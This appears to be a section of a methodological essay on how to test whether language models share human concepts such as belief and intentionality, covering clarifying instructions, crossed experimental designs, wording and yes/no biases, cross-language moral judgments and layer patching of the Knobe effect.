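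The remaining errors about belief look less like a failure to grasp the concept. Under the ban, models did best on "believe", at about 93%, and the figures imply an average of about 77% for "think", "suppose" and "am certain". A model that lacked the concept of belief would be unlikely to do best on the word for it. Weaker models may also have trouble with the task or the instruction. Llama 3.2 3B confirmed only 41% of true beliefs before the ban, and 66% of false ones under it. Sorting the explanations that models wrote under the ban would show whether the remaining mistakes still come from checking the facts. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed models such as GPT or Claude, and no such check exists for them.

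### When clarifying the question is a fair test

The study suggests a general test for cases where a model's verdicts differ from people's. Researchers can add an instruction that clarifies the question without hinting at the answer. If the verdicts then match the human pattern, the concept was already available to the model, and the original difference came from how it interpreted the question.

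The test can show that a model has the concept, but not that it lacks it. A model that still differs after the instruction may lack the concept, or it may have ignored the instruction. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, likewise warn against reading every failure as missing competence. A model can also have the concept available without using it. If a note-taking assistant corrects its user's beliefs when it should record them, having the right concept doesn't make it more useful.

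The instruction may have taught the models the answer, because "yes" was always correct and anything that made them more agreeable would have raised their scores. The instruction also referred to the user's "stated belief", which presupposes that the user has one. That phrase can't be the whole explanation, since the instruction permitting fact-checking contained it too and raised accuracy on false statements only to 56.8%, compared with 80.7% with the instruction not to fact-check. But telling a model that its job is not fact-checking may also suggest that "no" is unwelcome. Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to different positions among the options, which rules out a preference for the letter "A" but not for the word "yes". They also used questions about truth as a check, but only in the attention experiment.

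The natural control is to add questions to which the right answer is "no", such as "I don't believe that X. Do I believe that X?" A researcher can then measure how well the model tells the two situations apart:

$$D = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{the user has the belief}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{the user lacks it})$$

Suppose the instruction raises "yes" from 48% to 81% when the user has the belief. If "yes" stays at 10% when she lacks it, $D$ rises from 38 points to 71, and the instruction has helped the model distinguish the two situations. If "yes" also rises from 10% to 43% when she lacks it, $D$ is still 38 points, and the model has only become more likely to say "yes" in both. Nguyen and Salim list questions of mixed polarity like these as future work.

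An older study, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024), shows why the control matters. It used stories in which somebody unknowingly gives offence. In one, Lisa calls her friend's curtains horrible, not realising that they are new. When asked whether Lisa knew, GPT-4 tended to answer that the story didn't say. When asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time, so it could draw the inference but had not committed to it. LLaMA2-70B did better than people on the original question, where the right answer was always that the speaker did not know. The researchers then varied how likely the speaker was to know and found that this advantage was illusory. They suspect that the model was biased towards attributing ignorance.

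In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) included such controls when they tested 12 models on sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The sentence is absurd as a sincere statement, but it makes sense if a pupil reads the first half from a worksheet and adds the second as her own comment. With written reasoning switched on, describing the worksheet raised the models' acceptance of such sentences by 53 points on average. It raised acceptance of an ordinary control sentence by 6 points and lowered acceptance of a second control, an equally absurd sentence that the pupil did not read from the worksheet, by 4. The second sentence is the better control, because the models already accepted the ordinary one most of the time, which left less room for an increase.

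Even a well-controlled improvement does not show how the model reached its answer. Zheng and colleagues think their models recalled a rule about such sentences, which philosophers know as Moore's paradox. Moore's name appeared in more than 89% of the reasoning from the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5.

The test also requires agreement about which question is the right one. Everyone can accept that believing something differs from being right about it, but there is no such agreement about Knobe's chairman. Suppose a researcher tells a model to judge only whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and not whether he deserves blame. On the bias reading of the Knobe effect, this would clarify the question. On the concept reading, blame is part of what "intentionally" means, so the researcher would be telling the model to use a different concept.

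### People's answers shift too

Neither the KaBLE preprint nor the follow-up tested any people, so the human pattern that the instruction is supposed to restore is an assumption. Few people would probably answer "no" to "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" But clarifying a question can change people's answers as well as models', as Nagel and colleagues' follow-up question did in Gettier cases.

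The nearest human evidence on belief comes from *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), which compared 41 models with 613 people who each read a short story and completed its last sentence. For example, John puts a book in a box, and another character moves it to a basket while John is either watching or away. Some versions ended "John thinks the book is in the", which refers to his belief explicitly, and others ended "John looks for the book in the", which refers to it indirectly. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to John after "thinks", and the human shift was well within the range of the models' shifts. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Trott, 2026) found that "thinks" has this effect on models even when the character saw the move and his belief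 is true.

So mentioning the belief can itself change the answer. Saying that John "thinks" the book is in the box often suggests that it isn't, and a reader who notices this may answer wrongly when John saw everything. A researcher who gives a model a clarifying instruction should therefore give it to people too, in the same words. Otherwise the model's answers may match people's even though the instruction would have changed people's answers.

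## A design that separates conceptual difference from wording sensitivity

Most experiments on models' concepts rule out one rival explanation at a time. A single experiment can rule out several if it varies what happens in the cases separately from how the researcher asks about them. In Knobe's chairman case, for example, the researcher would measure the harm-help gap many times, for people and for a language model, under conditions that vary in several ways at once. The gap is the share of answers that call the harm intentional minus the share that call the help intentional.

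| What varies | Examples | Reason to vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Factor | A harmful or a helpful side effect | Its weight is the thing to compare |
| Case | The chairman, the lieutenant, ten unpublished stories | Any one story has peculiarities, and a model may remember a famous one |
| Phrasing | Different sentences, option orders and layouts | The verdict should not depend on them |
| Word for the concept | "Intentionally", "on purpose", "deliberately" | Near-synonyms may express slightly different concepts |
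| Response format | Yes or no, a seven-point scale, a free sentence | Each format has its own biases |

A fully crossed design with two versions of each of 12 stories, four phrasings, three words for the concept and three response formats has 864 prompts. Running each prompt 50 times gives 43,200 answers, which is affordable with a language model.

Human participants cost more to test than a language model. If about 80% of them say "yes" to the harm version and 24% to the help version, measuring the difference to within 10 points takes about 130 readers per version, or more than 1,000 for a single story in four phrasings. The researcher therefore gives each participant only a few randomly chosen prompts. No participant sees both versions of one story, because a reader who sees both may adjust one answer to fit the other. But the participants as a group must see the same phrasings as the language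 model, or the researcher can't tell whether a phrasing affects only the model.

The design should include response format as a factor because it also affects the answers. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that replacing the neutral options A and B with "yes" and "no" in English questions raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, though the models tested are now old.

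*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested newer models and found that reversing a yes-or-no question can miss some biases of this kind. A model might answer "yes" to "Do you oppose this?" because it favours the word itself, the word's place in the list of options, or affirming whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these biases by crossing "approve" and "oppose" with the order of the options and with neutral labels, in 1.35 million answers from ten models about 20 moral dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without written reasoning, leaned strongly towards the word "no" and more weakly towards the last option. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, seemed almost unbiased when Huang only reversed the question, but with neutral labels it had a preference of 0.42, out of a maximum of 1, for affirming whatever the question proposed.

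Leanings like these mostly cancel in the harm-help gap, unless they are strong enough to push both answers to 0% or 100%.

### Two kinds of difference in one equation

The researcher can then fit an equation that gives each source of variation its own term. Let $g$ be 0 for people and 1 for the language model, and let $f$ be 0 for the help version and 1 for the harm version. For case $c$ in phrasing $p$, the share of "yes" answers is

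$$y_{gfcp} = h_{gcp} + f\,\big[\beta + v_c + b_p + g\,(\delta + w_c + d_p)\big] + e$$

where $h_{gcp}$ is the share in the help version, $e$ is random noise, and everything in square brackets is the harm-help gap.

- $\beta$ is people's usual gap. A particular case changes it by $v_c$ and a particular phrasing by $b_p$, and these changes also apply to the language model.
- $\delta$ is the usual difference between the language model's gap and people's.
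- $w_c$ and $d_p$ are the amounts by which a case or a phrasing changes that difference.

A $\delta$ that stays clearly away from zero after allowing for the phrasings is the evidence for a conceptual difference. Wording sensitivity is the spread of the $d_p$. If a phrasing widens the gap equally for people and the language model, the change goes into $b_p$ and counts against neither. A wide spread in $w_c$ would mean that the difference depends on the story, perhaps because the stories also differ in an unlabelled factor.

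The words for the concept and the response formats get separate terms because the researcher deliberately chooses a few of each and wants to know about every one. For yes-or-no answers, statisticians usually apply this kind of equation to the log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so that predicted shares stay between 0% and 100%. This choice can change which gaps count as equal. Rises from 40% to 60% and from 5% to 25% are both 20 points, but the second is more than twice as large in log odds.

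#### People and two models in four phrasings

Here are invented harm-help gaps, in percentage points, for people and two language models.

| Phrasing | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 98 | 90 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 88 |
| 3 | 50 | 95 | 92 |
| 4 | 59 | 15 | 90 |
| Average | 56 | 57 | 90 |

On average, A looks almost exactly like people and B looks very different. But A's gap differs from people's by 43, -40, 45 and -44 points in the four phrasings, so it is never close to theirs. These differences average 1 point, with a margin of error of about 79 points. A's average also depends on which phrasings the researcher happened to write. With three phrasings like the first and one like the second, it would have been about 77.

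B's gap exceeds people's by 35, 28, 42 and 31 points on the four phrasings. The average is 34, with a margin of error of about 10, so the difference holds across phrasings. (The margins are wide because, with only four phrasings, a 95% margin is 3.18 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96.) A researcher who had used only phrasing 1 would have concluded that both models exaggerate the Knobe effect by similar amounts, while one who had used only phrasing 2 would have concluded that A barely shows it.

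### Why cases and phrasings are random effects

The margins of error above treat the four phrasings as random effects, meaning a sample from all the ways of asking the question. Treating them as fixed effects, meaning the only phrasings of interest, would give A a much smaller margin, but the conclusion would apply only to those four phrasings. A claim that a model shares the folk concept of intention has to hold for other phrasings, and for cases other than the chairman's.

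The distinction matters in practice because more data of one kind can't make up for too little of another. If the design has $N$ cases, $V$ phrasings and $R$ runs of each version in each phrasing, the standard error of the language model's part of $\delta$ is roughly

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NVR}}$$

where $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_d$ are the spreads of $w_c$ and $d_p$, and $\sigma_e$ is the noise from single runs. Suppose that $\sigma_w$ is 20 points, $\sigma_d$ is 15, and $\sigma_e$ is 71, the most it can be.

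| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 12 cases, 1 phrasing, 100 runs | 16.2 points |
| 12 cases, 1 phrasing, 1,000 runs | 16.1 points |
| 120 cases, 1 phrasing, 100 runs | 15.1 points |
| 12 cases, 8 phrasings, 100 runs | 7.9 points |

Ten times as many runs or cases hardly helps, while eight phrasings halve the error.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports the same problem in real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. Messing had language models judge the answers instead, and calculated the usual 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of the intervals contained the value they were meant to estimate. Adding comparisons lowered that percentage, because the intervals narrowed around the result for that particular judge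 and prompt. Wording isn't always a large source of error, though. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, models' accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, so $\sigma_d$ is worth measuring in a small pilot study before a large one.

Researchers still need to run each phrasing more than once to distinguish its effect from random variation between runs. Psychologists call ignoring this kind of variation the fixed-effect fallacy, and *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) extends the term to studies that take one output per prompt. Such studies may overestimate how much the prompt matters. *Brittlebench* (2026) treats its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound because the estimate can include run-to-run variation.

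Repeated runs of a model are also not a substitute for participants. Lin points out that analysing 1,000 outputs of one model as if they came from 1,000 people gives margins of error that are far too small.

The design assumes that the phrasings are a random sample of all possible phrasings. This is doubtful, because researchers write only a few, often by adjusting the same sentence. If those phrasings resemble each other more than other possible phrasings do, the estimate of $\sigma_d$ will be too low, and the language model will seem less sensitive to wording than it is. Having several people write the phrasings independently would help.

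### How reliability caps a correlation

The crossed design also shows how high a correlation between a model and people could possibly be. A measure's reliability is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same things with it. In this design, the researcher can compute the language model's harm-help gap for each story from half of the phrasings, compute it again from the other half, and correlate the two lists. If both the language model's gaps and people's gaps contain random error, the correlation between them will be lower than the true one:

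$$r_{observed} = r_{true}\sqrt{R_{model} \times R_{people}}$$

where each $R$ is a reliability. Lin gives the example of a measure with a reliability of 0.40, which can't correlate above $\sqrt{0.40} \approx 0.63$ even with a perfectly reliable one. If the human averages have a reliability of 0.8 and the language model's have 0.4, a true correlation of 0.9 will show up as about 0.51. A reader who sees only the 0.51 may take it for a difference in concepts.

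Averaging over many questions raises the ceiling considerably. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) compares 50 models' answers to questionnaire items that appear twice. For three items with identical prompts, the two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of cases and had a correlation of 0.55, which gives a ceiling of about 0.74. When the researchers averaged each model's answers over 35 repeated items, the correlation between the two averages was 0.915, which gives a ceiling of about 0.96. These figures describe how consistently the items rank different models and may not hold for how consistently one model ranks cases, but the same arithmetic applies.

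A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. Lin gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which shows the same maximum reading every time but gives little information about the water's temperature. His dual-validity framework therefore combines two sets of standards that psychologists have mostly developed separately.

One set of criteria concerns what a score means. Lin lists five kinds of evidence: whether the questions cover the subject, whether the answers come from the right sort of process, whether related answers fit together, whether the scores predict what they should, and what happens when people use them. The other set concerns cause and effect. A researcher has to show that only the intended change altered the answers, that the result extends to other prompts and models, that the change and the outcome represent what the theory is about, and that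 the statistics are sound. Both sets apply to a vignette experiment, because a model's verdict is a measurement of its concept and also the outcome of changing the factor.

In Lin's framework, stronger claims need more evidence. A researcher who uses a model only to sort texts may need to show little more than accuracy. To claim that the model simulates people, she has to show that its responses still match people's when the format and wording change in ways that preserve what the test measures. To claim that it helps explain human thinking, she also needs evidence about the model's internal processes. The crossed design can support a claim that a model sorts cases as people do, but not that it uses the same process.

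Lin also argues that giving models human tests and checking for a match is the wrong place to start, because a model may lack the attribute that the test measures in people. Anxiety, for example, involves a body and a sense of threat. This worry is weaker for concepts, if a concept is whatever guides how one sorts cases. A model that answers vignettes sorts cases somehow, so there is something to measure even if the process is unlike the human one.

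### A different concept or a more consistent answer

Model B's gap of 90 points differs from people's in every phrasing, but B may not have a different concept. Suppose 80% of people say "yes" to the harm version and 24% to the help version, while B says "yes" in about 97% and 7% of runs. B usually gives the majority's answer to both, so it may have the folk concept and show only the correct-answer effect.

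Whether that counts as a mismatch depends on which feature of a model's output corresponds to which measure of human behaviour. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) calls a rule specifying this correspondence a linking hypothesis. If the share of runs giving an answer corresponds to the share of people giving it, B is too uniform. But if repeated runs correspond to one person's answers on repeated occasions, B may be no more uniform than a typical person.

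Shah and colleagues review the use of foundation models, large pretrained systems that include language models, as models of human thinking. They divide a comparison into four stages: adapting the human task, choosing the linking hypothesis, comparing the results, and repeating the comparison with other models or altered versions of the same one. They advise researchers to try more than one linking hypothesis and to concentrate on the contrasts the original experiment was designed to test, because a model can fit the data well overall and still fail on those contrasts. In the causation study, for example, GPT-4 had the highest correlation with people but got abnormal deflation backwards. Adapting the task can also destroy the contrast. If a shortened help version no longer mentions that the chairman doesn't care about the environment, the two versions differ in his attitude as well as in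 the side effect.

Graded cases can separate greater consistency from a different concept. The researcher writes a series of stories between the clear cases and sees where the language model's answers change from "no" to "yes". Let $x$ be the log odds of people's "yes" answers to a story. The language model's answers may then follow a curve:

$$P(yes) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - m)/s}}$$

Here $m$ is the model's boundary, the point where it answers "yes" half the time, and $s$ is the width of the change from "no" to "yes". People have $m = 0$ and $s = 1$ by construction. A model can have the same boundary as people but a smaller $s$, so its answers are mixed over a narrower range of cases, or it can have a different boundary. The table gives invented figures for both possibilities.

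| Side effect of the chairman's program | People | Same boundary, more consistent ($m = 0$, $s = 0.42$) | Different boundary ($m = -0.85$, $s = 0.125$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forest grows back | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| A few trees grow | 30% | 12% | 50% |
| A pond changes colour | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| A few trees die | 70% | 88% | 100% |
| A river becomes poisonous | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Both models would have a gap of just over 90 points on the original pair of stories, but their answers about the pond would differ sharply. A model might also fit no such curve, for instance if it answered "yes" about the pond and "no" about the dead trees. That would suggest that its verdicts depend on a different factor.

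Giving every participant several of the graded stories would also show whether each person is inconsistent about the middle cases or whether people draw the line in different places. If individuals are as consistent as B, and their boundaries are scattered around B's, then B resembles a typical person and differs only from the group's pooled answers.

#### Stable because the cases are clear

Graded cases are also needed to check whether B is as insensitive to wording as it appears. Its answers are close to 0% and 100%, so a change in wording has little room to shift them. Huang fitted a similar curve to compare models' yes-or-no answers with the same models' graded ratings, and found that three configurations with almost no apparent wording bias had reached that result in different ways.

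- GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was near the point of indecision on 17 of 18 dilemmas, where wording has the most influence, and still showed almost no bias towards "yes" or "no".
- Gemini 3 Flash was near that point on only three. The fit suggests that it had two large biases in opposite directions, which its decided answers to the other dilemmas mostly hid.
- Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning changed so abruptly from "no" to "yes" that the data couldn't settle how susceptible it was.

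With at most 18 dilemmas, estimates for single models are rough. But a researcher who tests B only on the chairman can't tell which of these it resembles.

The response format also affects apparent consistency. Huang had models state a decision in their own words, without giving them options, and found that they committed to one course of action in about 97.5% of replies. Two other models that classified these replies agreed 99.3% of the time, and the decisions correlated with the graded ratings at 0.87 for the median configuration. Free answers therefore measure much the same judgment as the ratings and avoid the biases of "yes" and "no", but they don't show how close the decision was.

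### The same judgments in six languages

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, ran much of the crossed design on current models, but without human participants. They collected 1.1 million replies in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French from eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol.

The models judged up to 105 short moral stories, or 45 in Korean and French. Of the 105, 85 came from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a published set that people have rated for wrongness, and the researchers wrote the other 20. Before running any model, they sorted the stories into 26 acceptable acts, 46 contested ones and 33 violations.

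In each language they used four pairs of opposite terms, or three in Japanese. The English pairs were "wrong" and "right", "incorrect" and "correct", "oppose" and "support", and "disagree" and "agree". They asked about both terms of every pair in separate conversations, so a model said whether what Finn did was wrong in one and whether it was right in another. They averaged the two results to score each story, and the list of scores for one model in one language is its judgment profile. They also varied the question's form and the reply's format. A reply could be a free sentence, a sentence beginning with a verdict, a sentence beginning with "yes" or "no", or a single letter standing for a full statement such as "I support what Elsa did."

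Profiles from different formats mostly agreed, with a median correlation of 0.92 between free sentences and letters across the 48 combinations of model and language. Most of this agreement comes from the contrast between obviously acceptable and obviously wrong acts, which every model can tell apart. Removing each language's average profile lowered the correlation to 0.49, so the formats agreed less well on what is distinctive about a model.

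#### Changing the words or changing the model

The comparison most relevant to concepts uses letter answers and one pair of terms at a time. When Huang and colleagues changed the terms, for instance from "wrong" and "right" to "oppose" and "support", but kept the model and language, the median correlation between the two profiles was 0.82 (about 67% shared variance). When they changed the model but kept the language and terms, it was 0.72 (about 52%). Changing the terms therefore altered the results somewhat less than changing the model, but the two effects are close enough that someone comparing models with only one pair of terms could easily mistake one effect for the other.

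Noise must account for some of the loss in both figures, because a profile from a single pair of terms rests on fewer answers. Averaging over the pairs makes the profiles more reliable. The averaged profiles correlated at 0.81 between different models in the same language and at 0.88 between different languages in the same model. The table gives these average correlations for each group of stories.

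| Stories | Same model, different language | Same language, different model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Acceptable | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Contested | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Violations | 0.43 | 0.46 |

A model's judgments in one language resemble its own judgments in another more than they resemble other models' judgments in the same language, except on clear violations, which all the models judge to be wrong. With the average profile removed, the closest match to a profile was the same model in another language in 39 of 48 cases, compared with 5 expected by chance. These are the stable differences that the crossed design is meant to detect. They were much harder to detect when models answered in free sentences, where the closest match was the same model in only 15 cases. One possible reason is that 81% of the free-sentence scores were at one extreme or the other, compared with 49% of the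 letter scores. If so, the response format alone can make a model seem to show a stronger correct-answer effect. But part of the gap in extreme scores comes from averaging the letter scores over orders and runs. With only one order and one run, 57% of the letter scores were extreme.

All 48 combinations also leaned towards "no" on plain questions, and towards whichever statement contained the term in the question when they answered with letters. The lean towards "no" averaged 0.11 out of a maximum of 0.5, which lowered the share of "yes" answers by 11 percentage points.

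#### When "yes" means "I don't agree"

The largest disagreement appeared when the question was negative, as in "Do you not agree with what Finn did?" An English speaker who doesn't agree can answer either "yes" or "no" and mean the same thing, and conventions differ between languages. The researchers scored each reply twice, once by applying a fixed rule to the opening "yes" or "no" and once by having another language model classify the meaning of the whole sentence. The two readings conflicted in 31.3% of replies on average, compared with 3.3% for plain questions. Yet the profile based on sentence meaning still correlated at 0.94 with the profile from free sentences. The models' judgments had hardly changed, and the apparent inconsistency came from the rule for reading "yes" and "no".

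Even in English, similar-looking questions had different conventions for what "yes" meant. After "Don't you think it was wrong?", "yes" almost always meant that the act was wrong. After "Do you not oppose it?" or "Do you not agree with it?", "yes" usually confirmed the negative. A researcher who treated these questions as interchangeable would find a lot of wording sensitivity when there was little.

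Huang and colleagues have no human answers to the same questions. The published wrongness ratings, which come from English speakers, correlated with the models' free-sentence scores at 0.63 on average. This shows that people and the models rank the stories in a moderately similar order, but not whether people's verdicts change as much as the models' do when "oppose" replaces "wrong". Without that comparison, the figure of 0.82 could mean either that the models are oversensitive to word choice or that they are right that an act can be wrong without being one to oppose.

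### Deciding what counts as the same meaning

The whole design is at risk because a rewording may change the concept being tested. If "on purpose" requires the agent to want the result and "intentionally" does not, a respondent who answers differently for the two is using both correctly. The researcher has to decide which rewordings preserve the meaning, and that decision can determine the result.

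Estimates of wording sensitivity can depend heavily on which prompts are included. Messing's analysis of MMLU began with five prompts, but one omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many of the replies. Messing excluded that prompt because it changed the answer format. With the remaining four, wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. Including the fifth and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the figure to 70%. The exclusion was reasonable, but researchers could make models look much more or less steady by choosing prompts to suit the conclusion they want.

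Somebody who neither approves nor opposes can honestly answer "no" to both the "approve" question and the "oppose" question. Huang's analysis would count that as a bias towards "no", because it treats the two words as opposites and assumes that an indifferent respondent would answer both questions at random. In the study by Cheung and colleagues, from which Huang took some of the dilemmas, people showed no systematic lean towards "no" when the question was reversed, which suggests that most people don't answer "no" to both questions on dilemmas like these.

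The phrasings don't have to be perfect synonyms, as long as people and the language model receive the same ones and can both respond to any difference in meaning. If "on purpose" means something narrower than "intentionally", people's harm-help gap should shrink when the researcher uses "on purpose", and that change will go into $b_p$ in the equation for the gap. Only a change that people don't share counts as the language model's wording sensitivity.

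A language model may also distinguish two words that people use alike. Suppose that phrasings 1 and 3 in the invented example used "intentionally" and phrasings 2 and 4 used "on purpose". Model A's gap would then exceed people's by 43 and 45 points for one word and fall short by 40 and 44 for the other. These would be stable differences in how A uses the two words, even though it seemed to have no stable pattern. But if phrasings 2 and 4 instead differed by listing "no" before "yes", the same numbers would mean that A's answers depend on the order of the options. Four phrasings that each change several things can't distinguish these two explanations. Crossing the word for the concept with the other rewordings, so that each word appears in every order and layout, would separate them.

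The decision is less arbitrary if a separate group of people checks the wording before the main experiment. They could read two versions of a question and say whether someone could truthfully answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. This is stricter than asking whether the versions mean the same thing, since people may agree that they do out of politeness or haste. Including some pairs that clearly differ, such as "shame" and "shave", would show whether the group was paying attention. The researcher would set the required level of agreement before the check, and drop the versions that failed it before seeing any verdicts. When the two versions are in different languages, the group needs to include people who speak both. Huang and colleagues had native readers review the English, Chinese, German and Japanese materials, but not the Korean or French ones.

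Such a group can miss differences in meaning. Adding "knowingly" may seem harmless to someone comparing two questions side by side, but still change what readers infer about the chairman. If a version passes the check but people's gap still moves by 30 points, the group probably overlooked a difference in meaning. People may also disagree about whether two words are equivalent, as they do about finches, and no threshold will remove that disagreement.

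The language model can be asked the same question about the pairs. If it answers that neither "intentionally" nor "on purpose" can apply without the other in the chairman's case, but it gives different verdicts with the two words, its verdicts contradict that answer. If it answers that one can apply without the other, the researcher can ask it for the distinction and write new cases that fall on either side. If the distinction correctly predicts the model's verdicts on those cases, in several phrasings, that would be good evidence that the model has two concepts where people have one.

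## Looking for the concept inside the model

Answers alone can't show whether a model reaches its verdicts by the same process under every phrasing, but a researcher with access to the model's internals can look for a single internal state behind all the verdicts. To be evidence of a stable concept, that state would have to stay much the same when only the wording changes, and altering it would have to change the verdict. Meeting both conditions would give researchers a reason to expect the same verdicts under untested phrasings.

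Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text, as opposed to its weights, which stay the same from one text to the next. The model computes them layer by layer, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. For each token it keeps a long list of activations, and each layer reads the list, works out an update and adds it on. This running total is the residual stream:

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + u^{(l)}\big(h^{(l-1)}\big)$$

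Here $h^{(l)}$ is the stream after layer $l$, and $u^{(l)}$ is that layer's update, which also depends on the streams of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final token into probabilities for the next token. Upper layers receive information from lower layers only through the stream, which is why *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls it a bottleneck.

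### The Knobe effect before and after fine-tuning

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) looked for the Knobe effect inside three open models, each in a pretrained and a fine-tuned version. They used 80 short stories, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The researchers asked the models whether Bill intentionally caused the deaths, on a scale from 0 to 10.

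Each model rated every story 283 times, at temperatures drawn at random between 0.85 and 1.15. The stories come from *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* (Ngo, Kelly and colleagues, 2015), and the number 283 matches that paper's first experiment. The human figures in the table come from a different study, in which 22 people rated 20 of the 80 stories.

| Respondent | Harm stories | Help stories | Gap |
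|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, pretrained | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

The gap grew after fine-tuning in every family and in three models of other sizes. It rose from -0.05 to 1.70 in Llama 3.2 1B, from -0.09 to 3.08 in Gemma 2 2B, and from 0.39 to 6.07 in Gemma 2 27B, which is nearly twice the human gap.

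Raimondi and colleagues connect their results to the finding that models often amplify human biases. The two larger Gemma models fit this pattern, but the fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models have gaps only about half as large as people's. People's average help rating was below the middle of the scale, while the three fine-tuned models in the table all averaged above 6, so they leaned towards calling even the helpful side effects intentional.

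#### Do the pretrained models do the task at all?

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces the effect. But a pretrained model might show no gap simply because it isn't rating the stories. It continues documents, and the prompt, as printed in the paper, doesn't state that 0 means unintentional and 10 means intentional. If the model just writes any plausible number, the harm and help stories will get the same average rating.

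Suppose that a pretrained model responds to the story in a share $q$ of its runs and otherwise picks a number without regard to it. Its measured gap is then

$$\text{measured gap} = q \times \text{gap when it responds to the story}$$

If the pretrained Gemma 2 9B had the same tendency as its fine-tuned version, it would need to respond to the story in only 13% of runs to produce its gap of 0.51. The figure is 15% for Llama and 4% for Mistral. So the table fits equally well whether the pretrained models have not learned the asymmetry or have learned it but seldom do the task.

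The spread of the ratings adds some support. The average of 40 whole numbers picked at random from 0 to 10 has a standard deviation of 0.50. From one run to the next, the pretrained models' averages over 40 stories had standard deviations of 0.59 to 0.62, at least as much variation as random picking would produce. (The comparison assumes that ratings within a run are independent, which is doubtful, since the corresponding figure for the fine-tuned Gemma's harm ratings is too large for that.)

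Control stories could settle whether the absence of a Knobe effect in a pretrained model is meaningful. If the model rates planting a bomb to kill someone as no more intentional than tripping and knocking someone over, its ratings carry no information about intention, so the absence of the effect means nothing. Giving the model a few rated examples first would also make the task clearer.

Other evidence on the source of such effects is mixed. The leanings that Cheung and colleagues found in a Llama 3.1 chatbot also seemed to come from fine-tuning. But *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which separated the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning data and training randomness, found that pretraining was the main cause of models' cognitive biases. Both findings could be right if pretraining creates an asymmetry that appears only once the model answers questions reliably. Raimondi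 and colleagues themselves suggest that fine-tuning amplifies asymmetries latent in the pretrained model.

### Layer patching

To find where the effect arises, Raimondi and colleagues first compared the residual stream at the last prompt token in harm and help stories. The differences were slight in the pretrained models but marked in the middle and later layers of the fine-tuned ones. This comparison can't locate the Knobe effect by itself. Any model that represents the fact that babies die in one story and not in another should have different activations for the two, whatever its output about intention. And because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, a difference introduced by an early layer can still be there many layers later.

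Their main experiment intervened in the computation. Activation patching, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it, overwrites some of a model's activations with stored ones from a run on a different input. Layer patching instead keeps the input and takes the activations from a different model:

1. Run a story through the pretrained model and store its residual stream after layer $l$.
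2. Run the same story through the fine-tuned model, but overwrite its stream after layer $l$ with the stored one.
3. Let the remaining fine-tuned layers finish the computation, and record the rating.
4. Do this for all 80 stories and subtract the average help rating from the average harm rating.
5. Repeat the procedure for every other layer, one layer at a time.

Patching the most effective layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral, and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the effect is located in a small set of middle-to-late layers and that patching a single critical layer removes it.

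#### One patched layer replaces every layer below it

The algorithm replaces the whole residual stream, so the fine-tuned model's lower layers no longer have any influence on the rating. If $P$ stands for a pretrained layer and $F$ for a fine-tuned one, the patched model computes

$$\text{rating} = F_L\big(\dots F_{l+1}\big(P_l(\dots P_1(\text{story}))\big)\big)$$

Patching layer 15 therefore gives a model with 15 pretrained layers at the bottom and fine-tuned layers above, so it doesn't test layer 15 on its own.

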